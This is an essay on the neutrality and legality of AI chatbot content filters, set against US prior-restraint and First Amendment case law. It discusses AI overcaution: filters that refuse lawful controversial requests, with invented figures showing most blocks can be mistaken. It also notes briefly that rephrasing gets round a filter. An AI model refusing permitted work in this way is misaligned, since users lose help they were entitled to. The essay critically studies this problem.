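Unpopular opinions usually have more people who might object to them. Suppose that 80 people in a town of 100 hold one view and 20 hold the opposite, and that a quarter of the people who disagree with any post complain about it. A post for the majority view draws 5 complaints, and a post for the minority view draws 20. A filter that blocks posts expected to draw more than 10 complaints will block every post for the minority view and none for the majority view. This can happen even if nobody dislikes the minority and the posts on both sides are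 equally polite and accurate.

A developer that has human raters vote on what is divisive can make the imbalance worse. Suppose that, for each post, it picks three raters at random from a large population with the same 80–20 split, each rater flags any post they disagree with, and the majority decides. The vote will go against about 90% of posts expressing the minority view and 10% of posts expressing the majority view. A classifier trained on these labels will tend to reproduce the difference, even though the developer only asked raters to identify divisive posts.

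Real raters are more tolerant than that, and the argument has exceptions. If the 20 dissenters were more than four times as ready to complain as the other 80, the majority's post would draw more complaints. On an evenly divided subject, both posts might fail the filter. Some very unpopular opinions, such as the belief that the earth is flat, provoke little anger because hardly anyone feels threatened by them. The filter therefore burdens whichever opinions most upset the people whose reactions the developer counts. Those people may be raters, journalists, employees or officials, and an opinion that is common in the country may be rare among them. How far this happens between the American left and right is an empirical question.

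A filter on controversy may block a dissenter even when she writes politely, because people object to her opinion itself. A developer might reply that it withholds only the most heated material, and that people often react to how something is written rather than to the opinion. This is partly true, since a sneering post about transgender athletes will anger more people than a calm one. But a developer that objects to sneering can ban it directly, and dissenters could then comply by writing politely.

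### Refusing the whole subject

The argument seems not to apply to a rule that blocks a subject for everyone. Suppose a chatbot won't write about rent control for tenants or landlords. This rule doesn't depend on which opinion causes more anger, and by Kagan's reasoning it is less suspect than a rule against one side. It also gives the developer's staff fewer chances to act on their own politics.

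However, one side may need more help than the other. Someone who wants a city to adopt rent control has to persuade people to change the law, while opponents win if nothing happens. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that declining to take a position implicitly favours the stronger side. Even stating a neutral fact can have the same effect. In one of their examples, a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies only that the current share is 30%, which the user may take as an endorsement of that figure.

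A filter on controversy tends to favour existing law, because people who want change usually need to explain something unfamiliar and so, on average, lose more when a widely used chatbot won't discuss the subject. This won't hold in every case. A tenant whom the chatbot turns away may find a newspaper that favours rent control, and a landlord who opposes it might have needed the chatbot more.

The rule also favours whoever defines the subject. For example, a developer must decide whether a question about why rents are rising counts as a question about rent control. If the chatbot answers with a standard account of supply and demand, it presents most of the case against rent control as economics. If it refuses, the rule also blocks ordinary facts about housing. Similarly, a developer that treats abortion as politics and pregnancy as health must decide how to classify a question about ending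 a pregnancy, and either choice will seem biased to somebody.

Judges have trouble with such boundaries too, as the five-to-four split in *Rosenberger* showed. *Content Under Pressure* (2022) describes a Supreme Court argument over digital signs in Austin, Texas, in which Justice Stephen Breyer suggested to a lawyer that "maybe you can't explain" what makes a restriction discriminatory. The Court held that the city's distinction between signs advertising something on the same site and signs advertising something elsewhere was content neutral, but the article says the Court left the meaning of that term unclear.

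The definition is especially unreliable when the developer chooses subjects because they are controversial. An opinion that almost everyone accepts escapes the filter because it doesn't look like one side of a dispute, while a challenge to it does. In 1952, such a filter might well have allowed the statement that homosexuality was a disorder, treating it as medicine, and blocked an essay arguing that it wasn't. A shop that limits its chatbot to questions about refunds avoids this problem because it chooses the subject based on its business, not on what people are arguing about.

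### Three meanings of neutrality

People use the word "neutral" for at least three properties of a rule:

- **Neutral rule:** the test the rule applies doesn't depend on which side a text takes.
- **Even application:** whoever applies the rule treats matching cases alike.
- **Equal effect:** the rule leaves each side equally well or badly off.

A rule can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a certain slur about Asians in any context, and applies this rule consistently. The test and its application are the same for everyone, but the rule burdens Tam, who wants to use the word against racists, more than it burdens a racist who is content to use a different insult.

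A private developer could adopt neutrality as an ethical standard, as long as it looks beyond a rule's wording. *Tam* and *Forsyth* show why "Decline anything that many people find offensive" fails: the outcome depends on how popular an opinion is, even though the rule mentions no viewpoint. Rules about what a text does work better. A rule against threatening a named person or inventing a quotation applies in the same way whether the writer wants higher or lower rents.

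It is also possible to apply a filter evenly. Kagan tested Colorado's law by imagining its mirror image, and a developer can do much the same with paired prompts, two requests that differ only in the political side they favour. If the model writes a post for rent control but refuses an equally civil one against it, either the model is faulty or the rule favours one side. A single pair proves little because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer, so the developer has to repeat each pair many times.

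Fisher and colleagues also propose a test that varies the background information accompanying a request. A model passes if M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the model, x is the request, and K and L are two sets of background information. If K identifies the user as a conservative and L as a progressive, the model should give both roughly the same answer. This test checks whether a model treats different people alike, so a model could pass it and still fail a paired-prompt test of whether it treats opposing requests alike, or vice versa.

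Equal effect on each side is a poor standard. A developer would have to know what each side would have achieved without the chatbot, and nobody does. It would also have to decide what to do when the evidence favours one side. An accurate answer about vaccines and autism hurts one campaign and helps another, and a developer could equalise the effect only by making the answer worse. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn that pursuing neutrality may require a system to include misinformation. Unequal effects are still worth investigating because they may reveal a badly drawn rule or careless raters, but the developer has nothing to correct if they arise because one side's claims are false.

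Some philosophers would reject even the modest standards because they think neutrality is impossible. Fisher and colleagues collect several of their arguments. A moderate position is still a position, so a model can't become neutral by moving to the centre. A neutral model is supposed to show tolerance and civility, but these are values that some people reject. No one can fully verify neutrality, because a decision's consequences are uncertain and its motives are hidden. Training also makes neutrality harder in practice, because the people who write the text and rate the answers have their own opinions.

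These arguments refute a developer's claim to have no influence on politics at all, but they don't show that all rules are equally partisan. Fisher and colleagues answer by quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, himself a critic of neutrality as a political ideal, who said that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A referee who grew up supporting one of the teams is still more neutral if he applies the offside rule to both than if he applies it to only one. Similarly, a model that writes competent posts for and against rent control is more neutral than one that writes only posts in favor, even if the first model's wording shows a slight preference.

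Degrees of neutrality don't always produce a clear ranking, though, because a rule may be more neutral in one sense and less in another. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction favours the stronger side, but they still rate refusal as fair, though unhelpful and restrictive for users. Both judgements can be right if "fair" means that a refusal treats opposing requests alike. A developer that prefers refusal for that reason applies its rule evenly but accepts an unequal effect. Helping both sides could have reduced that effect, though probably not removed it.

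## Is an output filter a form of prior restraint?

In American law, a prior restraint is an official measure that stops speech before it reaches the public, rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts hardly ever allow one against the press. An output filter similarly blocks an answer before anyone has read it.

Legally, a company's own filter is not a prior restraint, because the First Amendment binds only government. That can change if officials pressure the company into filtering. Many of the reasons for distrusting prior restraint still apply to private filters, because they concern how advance screening works, whoever does it.

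### From licensed printing to the Pentagon Papers

England licensed its printers for most of two centuries. *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (Thomas Emerson, 1955) describes the Licensing Act of 1662, which required printers to enter each work with the Stationers' Company, a government monopoly, and get an official's approval. The Act limited the country to twenty master printers and let officers search shops and houses, except those of peers, for suspect material. Parliament let the system lapse in 1695, mostly because it had become petty and unwieldy. The House of Commons took no position on the merits of unlicensed printing. Prosecutions for seditious libel and blasphemy then became more frequent.

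The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone drew a principle from this history. Liberty of the press, he wrote, "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications", and anyone who publishes something illegal must take the consequences. This principle alone protects very little, since a government could let everyone publish and then jail whomever it disliked. The Supreme Court later read the First Amendment as limiting punishment too, but it kept Blackstone's special hostility to restraints imposed before publication.

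The U.S. Supreme Court first struck down a law as a prior restraint in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The Minnesota law let judges close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The Saturday Press, a Minneapolis weekly, had accused the police chief of graft and of illicit relations with gangsters, and after nine issues the county attorney got an order against it. If its owner, Near, published again without satisfying a judge that the new paper was acceptable, he risked up to a year in jail for contempt. Five of the nine justices called this "the essence of censorship".

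The four dissenters replied that nobody in Minnesota had to get approval before publishing, and that the order came only after the offending issues had appeared. Emerson concedes that this objection had some formal merit. In practice, he argues, an editor whom one judge could jail without a jury would show that judge anything doubtful before publishing it.

In *Near*, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed for exceptions, such as blocking publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. The federal government tried to rely on such an exception in 1971, when it asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. Four days after hearing argument, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* that the government had not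 overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints.

The justices in the majority disagreed about what could justify a prior restraint. Justice Hugo Black thought courts could never ban the publication of news. Justice William Brennan would have required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. Justice Byron White was confident that publishing the documents would do substantial damage, but he still voted for the newspapers and warned them that prosecutors might charge them after they published.

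### Why advance control does more damage

White's position makes sense only if how speech is controlled matters separately from what speech is controlled. Emerson, who taught law at Yale, explained why the method might matter. He was thinking mainly of a system in which an executive official approves speech in advance.

Licensing makes it easy to suppress a work. To punish a publisher, officials have to find the offending work, build a case and spend money on it, which makes them more hesitant. A licenser can suppress a work with "a simple stroke of the pen", and the citizen then has to challenge the decision. A licenser also has far more chances to make a mistake than a prosecutor, because licensers review every work, including the harmless and the borderline, while prosecutors review only the few that draw complaints.

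The work is also never tested in open court. A licenser can block it simply by disapproving, without having to prove guilt to a jury under strict rules of evidence as a prosecutor must, and judges who review administrative decisions tend to defer to the official. Much of this happens out of sight, so the public seldom learns what the licenser banned or why. Delay alone can defeat a work, because a film or news story may be worthless by the time somebody releases it.

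Emerson thought the worst problem might be the censor's job itself. A censor's career depends on finding things to suppress, and people who want a work suppressed complain more loudly than those who would have liked to read it. The encyclopedia article *Prior Restraint and Censorship* likewise notes that when officials review everything before publication, "doubt tends to produce suppression".

Emerson admits that some publishers preferred licensing because it told them what they could print without risking prison. He thought it still harmed the public, because it gave bolder writers no chance to publish and risk punishment. He also accepted that a state that punished speech ruthlessly enough could silence more people than a licenser would. His view that licensing is worse than later punishment is therefore a judgement about how the two usually work in a fairly open society.

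### The safeguards in *Freedman*

Films were the main exception to the ban on licensing. Maryland made cinemas submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. In 1962 the Baltimore theatre owner Ronald Freedman deliberately showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution of 1916. Maryland convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film.

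The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) threw out the conviction. The justices let states go on requiring advance submission, but only with these safeguards:

- **Burden of proof:** the censor has to go to court and prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.
- **Speed:** the censor must license the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and any ban in the meantime may only preserve the status quo.
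- **A judge's decision:** a court must promptly give a final ruling.

Maryland offered none of these safeguards. In the one reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the film was not finally cleared for six months. "Because the censor's business is to censor", Brennan wrote, a board may care less about free expression than a court does. He noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. But he cited only three, and exhibitors presumably appealed when they expected to win, so the reversals are weak evidence of how often the board was wrong overall. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to Chicago and found its process too slow, because the censors could take 50 to 57 days before going to court.

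These safeguards would not make an official filter on controversial but lawful content constitutional. *Freedman* lets a state screen films to catch obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. A board that followed every rule would have to prove in court that an essay on reparations was unprotected, and it would lose.

### Why a company's own filter doesn't count

Official film censorship has nearly vanished in the United States. *Prior Restraint and Censorship* credits both the courts' demands and the film industry's voluntary ratings. No exhibitor could challenge those ratings under *Freedman*, because the ratings system is private and *Freedman* applies only to state action, meaning conduct attributable to government.

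The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit organisation to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system, where residents can air their own programmes. Two producers said the organisation had punished them for a film criticising it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors", so the producers had no First Amendment claim.

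A private body can count as the state if it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed. Willamette Law Online's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) reports that five justices held that running public access channels was not such a function, and that four dissented. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a government licence or heavy regulation did not make the operator part of the state either. The Chamber had filed a brief urging the Court to protect companies that open their property to speakers.

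The American Constitution Society's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* criticizes the decision because the majority wanted to protect owners' editorial freedom, though New York law gave the owners of these channels none. That objection is much weaker for a chatbot, and if the operator in *Halleck* was private, a chatbot's developer plainly is too. No city appointed OpenAI or Anthropic to answer questions, governments have never had a monopoly on writing essays, and no general rule requires a developer to carry whatever the public submits.

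A user who can't get a chatbot to write a post about transgender athletes therefore has no prior restraint claim against the company, however unreasonable the refusal. This holds even if millions of people rely on the chatbot, because the test depends on the kind of function a company performs, not how many people it serves.

### When officials lean on the company

Governments can also censor through private companies, and courts have treated that as state action since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth had no power to ban anything, but it sent book distributors letters on official stationery naming titles it found "objectionable" for under-18s. The letters thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and reminded them that the Commission could recommend prosecution. The Commission also sent lists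 of these titles to the police.

Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler, received at least 35 of these notices. It stopped filling orders for the listed publications, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. A police officer usually visited to ask what action it had taken. By January 1960 the lists contained 108 publications, mostly magazines but also the novel *Peyton Place*. The state's attorney general conceded that some weren't obscene.

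Rhode Island said it was only giving advice. Brennan answered that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", and he described the scheme as a system of prior administrative restraints. The books were already in print, so a prior restraint can evidently stop circulation as well as first publication. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought a distributor could have ignored the notices and defended the books in court.

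Harlan's answer is weak because Silverstein had little reason to go to court. As Brennan pointed out, a distributor who loses a few titles doesn't lose enough to sue over them, which is partly why the Court let the publishers sue. An AI developer is in much the same position. If an official complains about what its chatbot writes on one subject, the company loses almost nothing by blocking that subject, and most of the loss falls on users who never hear of the complaint.

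Officials may still argue with companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes a line between convincing and coercing. That line comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. The gun-rights group said that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressured banks and insurers to drop it because of its politics. FIRE's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* mentions a 2018 meeting with Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. According to the group, she offered at that meeting to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

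The Court held that this would be unconstitutional if it happened. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses that the holding was conditional, because a lower court had dismissed the suit before trial and the justices had to assume that the allegations were true. The NRA never got to prove them in that suit, because the appeals court dismissed it again in 2025, holding that Vullo was immune from damages.

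By this standard, a senator who calls a chatbot's essays on abortion a disgrace is only trying to persuade the developer. A regulator who makes the same complaint and adds that she is still deciding whether to open an investigation is probably coercing the developer. The most important consideration is whether the official has power over the company and hints at using it.

Even real pressure may be impossible to challenge in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Six justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they weren't entitled to bring the case. The platforms had their own reasons for restricting such posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials, so the users couldn't tie the harm they had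 suffered to particular officials or show that it was likely to recur. The Court did not rule on whether the officials had coerced anyone. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought at least one user had standing.

This would be even harder for chatbot users. Someone whose post is deleted knows the date and usually has a copy, but someone who gets a refusal, or an answer with an argument missing, can't know what the model would have written a month earlier. Repeated audits might supply some of the missing evidence. A jump in refusals on a subject the week after a regulator's letter would be worth a judge's attention, though coincidence or a routine update could also explain it.

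A successful suit might not restore the blocked answers either. The publishers in *Bantam Books* sued the commissioners, and the gun group sued Vullo. A court can order officials to stop making threats, but the developer may still choose to keep its new filter.

### A filter beside a licensing board

The legal difference leaves open whether a filter has the faults that Emerson found in licensing. It has several of them, and escapes others.

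| Feature | Licensing board | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A public official | A company, mostly through software |
| What it examines | Every work in its field | Potentially every prompt and answer |
| Effort needed to block | A signature | None, once it is running |
| Time taken | Days to months | Usually seconds |
| Openness | Often partly concealed | Ranges from a plain refusal to silent omission |
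| Review | A court, perhaps slowly | Usually none for a single refusal |
| Ways round it | Illegal | Rephrase, switch models or write unaided |
| Penalty for going round it | A fine or jail | At worst, a closed account |

A filter can cover more speech than any censorship board could, and with less effort. A classifier can check even a private question that the user never means to publish, whereas the Stationers' Company never read people's private letters. Blocking one more answer takes no staff time for the developer.

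Incentives are more mixed. The people who build a classifier have careers to advance, and a single appalling answer can draw more press than ten thousand needless refusals. But several developers have sharply reduced refusals, which annoy paying customers, a pressure Maryland's board didn't face.

The comparison with prior restraint fails most clearly because a filter leaves people free to speak by other means. Freedman committed a crime by showing a harmless film without permission. A woman whose chatbot won't write her leaflet can reword her request, try a competitor, or write the leaflet herself and hand it out, and the developer can't stop her. Usually the filter has withheld help with a new work rather than blocked an existing one.

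None of this helps if the chatbot has left something out without telling her. A hidden omission is therefore much more like licensing than a visible refusal is.

Emerson's comparison also raises the question of whether a developer could act afterwards instead of filtering. It could let the model answer freely and then close the accounts of people who use the answers to harass someone. That wouldn't work for bomb instructions, because nobody can undo an explosion, and the case for acting first resembles Brennan's troopship example. An offensive essay on immigration is different because other people can respond to it after it appears.

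### Most blocks can be mistakes

A system that checks everything can make many errors even if it is rarely wrong about any one item. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 seek unlawful content. Its filter catches 95% of those (950) and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest (9,990).

The filter stops 950 unlawful requests and 9,990 lawful ones. Only about 9% of its 10,940 blocks are correct, because lawful requests are so much more common that 1% of them outnumbers nearly all the unlawful ones. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are unlawful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *w* the share of lawful requests that it wrongly blocks, then:

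Share of blocks that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

Changing one or two of the invented figures at a time shows which of them matter.

| Unlawful requests per million | Caught | Lawful requests blocked | Unlawful stopped | Lawful stopped | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
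| 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 3% | 990 | 29,970 | 3% |

Wrongly blocking fewer lawful requests helps far more than catching more unlawful ones, which makes little difference. The last row shows what might happen if a nervous developer made the filter more sensitive. That filter would block 40 more unlawful requests than the one in the first row, but also 19,980 more lawful ones, or about 500 for each extra unlawful one.

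A developer could easily miss this. If it tests the filter in the first row on 1,000 unlawful requests and 1,000 lawful ones, the filter will block 960, and 950 of those blocks, or 99%, will be correct. But half of the test requests are unlawful, which is 500 times the share among the requests the chatbot receives.

A filter can be worthwhile even if few of its blocks are correct. In the first row, 99% of lawful requests still go through. Irritating 9,990 users would be easy to justify if each of the 950 unlawful requests blocked could have led to a death, but hard to justify if most were for something trivial, such as a pirated song lyric. The mistakes also won't be spread evenly across subjects. If all 9,990 fell among 50,000 requests about, say, religion and extremism, the filter would block a fifth of those requests.

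If a block counts as correct only when it stops unlawful content, a filter aimed at controversial but lawful content makes no correct blocks, however accurately it detects controversy. Its developer has to defend it on other grounds.

### What a chatbot could borrow from *Freedman*

No chatbot could hold a court hearing over each refusal, but a developer could copy much of what the hearing was for.

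Notice is the simplest part, since a chatbot can at least tell a user when it has withheld something. The publishers in *Bantam Books* got no warning before the commission listed their titles. Giving reasons is harder. Silverstein learned only that a book was "objectionable", which could have meant obscene or merely bad for the young. A useful reason would identify the rule applied, and it should come from the filter's own record because a model's account of itself is unreliable. If the refusal comes from training, there may be no such record, and the developer can honestly offer only its best guess.

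Explaining why a filter blocked a request is risky when the request is dangerous, because someone planning a bombing can use the explanation to improve his next attempt to get past the filter. That risk doesn't justify a developer's refusal to explain why its filter blocks writing about reparations.

Appeals could be practical at this scale if a model handled the first round and people heard only the appeals of users who still objected. Suppose a slower, more careful model rechecks the 10,940 blocks in the first example, upholds 95% of the correct ones and reverses 90% of the mistaken ones. About 900 unlawful requests and 1,000 lawful ones stay blocked, so the share of correct blocks rises from 9% to nearly half. These figures are also invented, and they assume that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which it might if the developer trained both on the same examples.

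Applied to an output filter, *Freedman*'s burden of proof means that the user gets the answer by default in uncertain cases, and the developer has to identify an injury before withholding it.

The independent judge is the hardest safeguard to copy, because a company reviewing its own refusals has the same interest as a censor in finding that it was right. It could let outsiders examine a random sample of blocks and publish how many were mistaken, much as Maryland's courts exposed the board's errors. When a court cleared a film in Maryland, every cinema in the state could show it. Appeals against a filter would similarly be far more useful if the developer also corrected the filter for everyone else who asks the same thing.

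## Can the US government require or forbid such filtering?

The First Amendment probably prevents the US government from requiring chatbot developers to withhold controversial but lawful content, or from forbidding them to do so. Both conclusions assume that the amendment protects chatbot output, which the Supreme Court has never decided. These limits have mattered more since July 2025, when the Trump administration began acting against what it calls "woke AI", first through federal purchasing and then through regulation.

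### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

A language model has no constitutional rights, so anyone who wants constitutional protection for its answers has to point to a person or company whose rights a law would infringe. Lawyers have pointed to the developer, to the user as a speaker, and to the user as a reader.

The developer's claim relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, and Texas had barred removals based on viewpoint. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full scope. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. Three justices considered that explanation nonbinding commentary.

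Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American advocacy groups, argue that developers make similar choices when they select a model's training data, the behavior that training rewards, and the model's instructions. They add that the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection in 2011, even though what appears on the screen depends on the player.

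The comparison with a platform is imperfect because a platform chooses among posts people have written, while a model writes something its developer has never seen. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, raised a related doubt. She asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine which posts those are.

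The answer may depend on which layer of the filter is responsible. Anthropic employees wrote Claude's instruction to make the best case for a political position and then add opposing views, which is about as editorial as a newspaper's style guide. GPT-4.1's refusal to repeat an article about the Uyghurs, supposedly because of its length, doesn't appear to be anyone's choice. If courts share Barrett's doubt, a developer will have a strong First Amendment claim for the rules it wrote down, but a weak one for refusals it can't explain.

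The user's claim as a speaker is simpler. If a woman uses a model to turn her notes into a leaflet, a law that bars the model from helping makes it harder for her to speak. Governments can't avoid the First Amendment by restricting the tools of speech instead of the speech. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The claim is weaker for someone who only asks for the model's opinion, because that person is hardly speaking.

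The right to receive information also covers a chatbot's user. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Post Office had detained a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, an American pamphleteer. A foreign government's publisher could hardly claim First Amendment rights in the United States, but the Court ruled as it did because the law burdened the people the mail was addressed to. A chatbot's user is in a similar position, as a reader with First Amendment rights who receives material from a source that has none.

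In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 case about officials' pressure on social media companies, the Supreme Court warned that a right for anyone to sue over someone else's suppressed speech would be "startlingly broad". It required a concrete connection between the listener and the speaker. A chatbot user has that connection when the filtered answer was a response to their own question.

These claims protect against different laws. Both the developer and the user can object if the government orders a filter, because both lose something. If the government forbids one, the developer can still object, but the user may welcome the ban. A reader's right also presupposes a willing speaker, so it gives nobody a constitutional claim to an answer the developer would rather withhold.

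### The sceptics and *Garcia*

Some legal scholars think AI outputs have no speaker. Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody intends to say what a model produces, because the developer built a system that can write almost anything and the user doesn't know what will come back. Sceptics also point out that developers describe an answer as their own expression when they face regulation, but as a machine's unpredictable output when someone is injured. If every answer got full speech protection, legislators might struggle to regulate models that give dangerous advice.

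A federal judge in Florida took these doubts seriously. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. She sued the service's operator, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

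In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. She drew on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*. The ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial judge, who left room for the company to try again with better arguments. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

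In a later case, xAI sued in July 2026 over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to a person's picture, claiming that it restricted speech based on its content. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused in September to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, but the case concerns fake images of real people, so a ruling might have little bearing on essays.

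Even if the sceptics clearly won, the government would not be free to regulate controversial content however it liked. Burning a flag isn't speech in the ordinary sense, but in 1989 the Supreme Court overturned a Texas conviction for it because the state objected to the message. A law that stopped chatbots from writing about reparations would target a message just as plainly. The sceptics' arguments are stronger for a law about dangerous design, such as one that requires a companion chatbot to direct a suicidal child to help, because its purpose doesn't depend on anyone's opinions.

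### A law that orders filters

If Congress required every chatbot to decline requests for "divisive" essays about race, the law would be content-based and therefore subject to strict scrutiny. The government would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a less restrictive measure would work about as well, the government would have to use that instead.

This law would fail at both steps. Avoiding division is not a compelling interest, since the First Amendment exists largely to protect argument about public questions. The government might cite the compelling interest of preventing racist violence, but it would have to explain why it had blocked historians and schoolchildren along with violent people, why the same essay remained legal in a magazine, and why it couldn't simply prosecute the violence. If Congress banned only essays in favour of reparations,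 the law would also discriminate by viewpoint, which is why Colorado's counselling law failed in *Chiles v. Salazar*.

Governments can restrict a few kinds of speech without passing this test. The main ones are narrow, as the examples show.

| Exception | What the government or plaintiff must show | May fall inside | Falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | The speaker meant to cause imminent lawless action, and it was likely | A message urging an angry crowd to storm a courthouse now | An essay arguing that revolution is sometimes justified |
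| Threats | A serious expression of intended violence, by someone who at least consciously ignored how it would be taken | A letter telling a councillor that she will be shot | A poem looking forward to a king's downfall |
| Obscenity | The work as a whole appeals to prurient interest, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value | Some hard-core pornography | A frank summary of *Gender Queer* |
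| Defamation | A false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, made with some degree of fault | An invented report that a neighbour is a thief | A harsh opinion of the neighbour's politics |

The Supreme Court has resisted adding to the list of categories of speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. In 2010 the federal government defended a ban on depictions of animal cruelty by proposing that courts weigh the value of each kind of speech against the harm it causes. The Court called that idea "startling and dangerous". In 2012 it refused to create a general exception for lies, in a case about a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. A law requiring chatbots to suppress "misinformation" would therefore be hard to defend in court, even if it covered only false statements.

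These exceptions also depend on what the speaker intended or knew. A model may not intend anything, so a court would have to consider the developer or the user instead. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist received a ChatGPT response that wrongly described Walters as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The outcome might differ if a user believed such a claim and passed it on.

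A California case gives a fair indication of how courts would treat a broader law. In 2024 the state banned people from distributing certain deceptive AI-made or altered election material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. That October a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He accepted that deepfakes could damage elections, but thought the state could rely on narrower tools, such as defamation law and replies from the people depicted.

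Legislators have more power to restrict speech when they are protecting children. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages, applying a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. But the Texas law covered only sexual material that states may keep from minors. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law that restricted the sale of violent video games to children. A state could probably require chatbots to withhold pornography from a 13-year-old, but probably not arguments about immigration.

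### A law that forbids filters

A law might instead require a chatbot to write for either side of any lawful dispute. Florida had a similar law for newspapers, which entitled political candidates to have their replies printed when a paper attacked them. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* attacked Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, and he demanded that it print his replies. His lawyers argued that a handful of owners had come to control what the public could read. The Supreme Court took that concern seriously but ruled unanimously against him in 1974, because the statute let the government override editors' decisions about what to print.

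Kagan applied the same principle in *Moody*. Texas had said it wanted to correct the balance of opinion on the platforms, and she replied that government may not try to "un-bias" private expression it considers biased. She added that Texas would lose even under intermediate scrutiny, the less demanding test for laws that burden speech only incidentally, because that test requires an aim unrelated to suppressing expression. A state that wants a different mix of opinions can't avoid this problem by showing that chatbots deserve less protection than newspapers.

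The closest precedent for a filter on political content may be *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014). Several New Yorkers who wrote about democracy in China sued Baidu, the Chinese search company, claiming it kept their work out of its American search results at the Chinese government's behest. A federal judge dismissed the suit. He treated the results as Baidu's editorial judgement and held that the First Amendment protects a private company's right to disfavour writing about democracy. If that reasoning is right, a user whose chatbot won't write about the Tiananmen massacre has no better claim, however poor the reason for the refusal. But this was one trial court's opinion about ranking web pages, and it doesn't bind courts deciding cases about generated text.

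Supporters of a neutrality law have precedents too. In 1980 the Supreme Court let California require a shopping centre to admit people collecting signatures, and in 2006 it let Congress require law schools that took federal money to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. Nobody would have thought the shopping centre or the law schools endorsed their visitors, and similarly, few people would think OpenAI believes everything in an essay a user requested.

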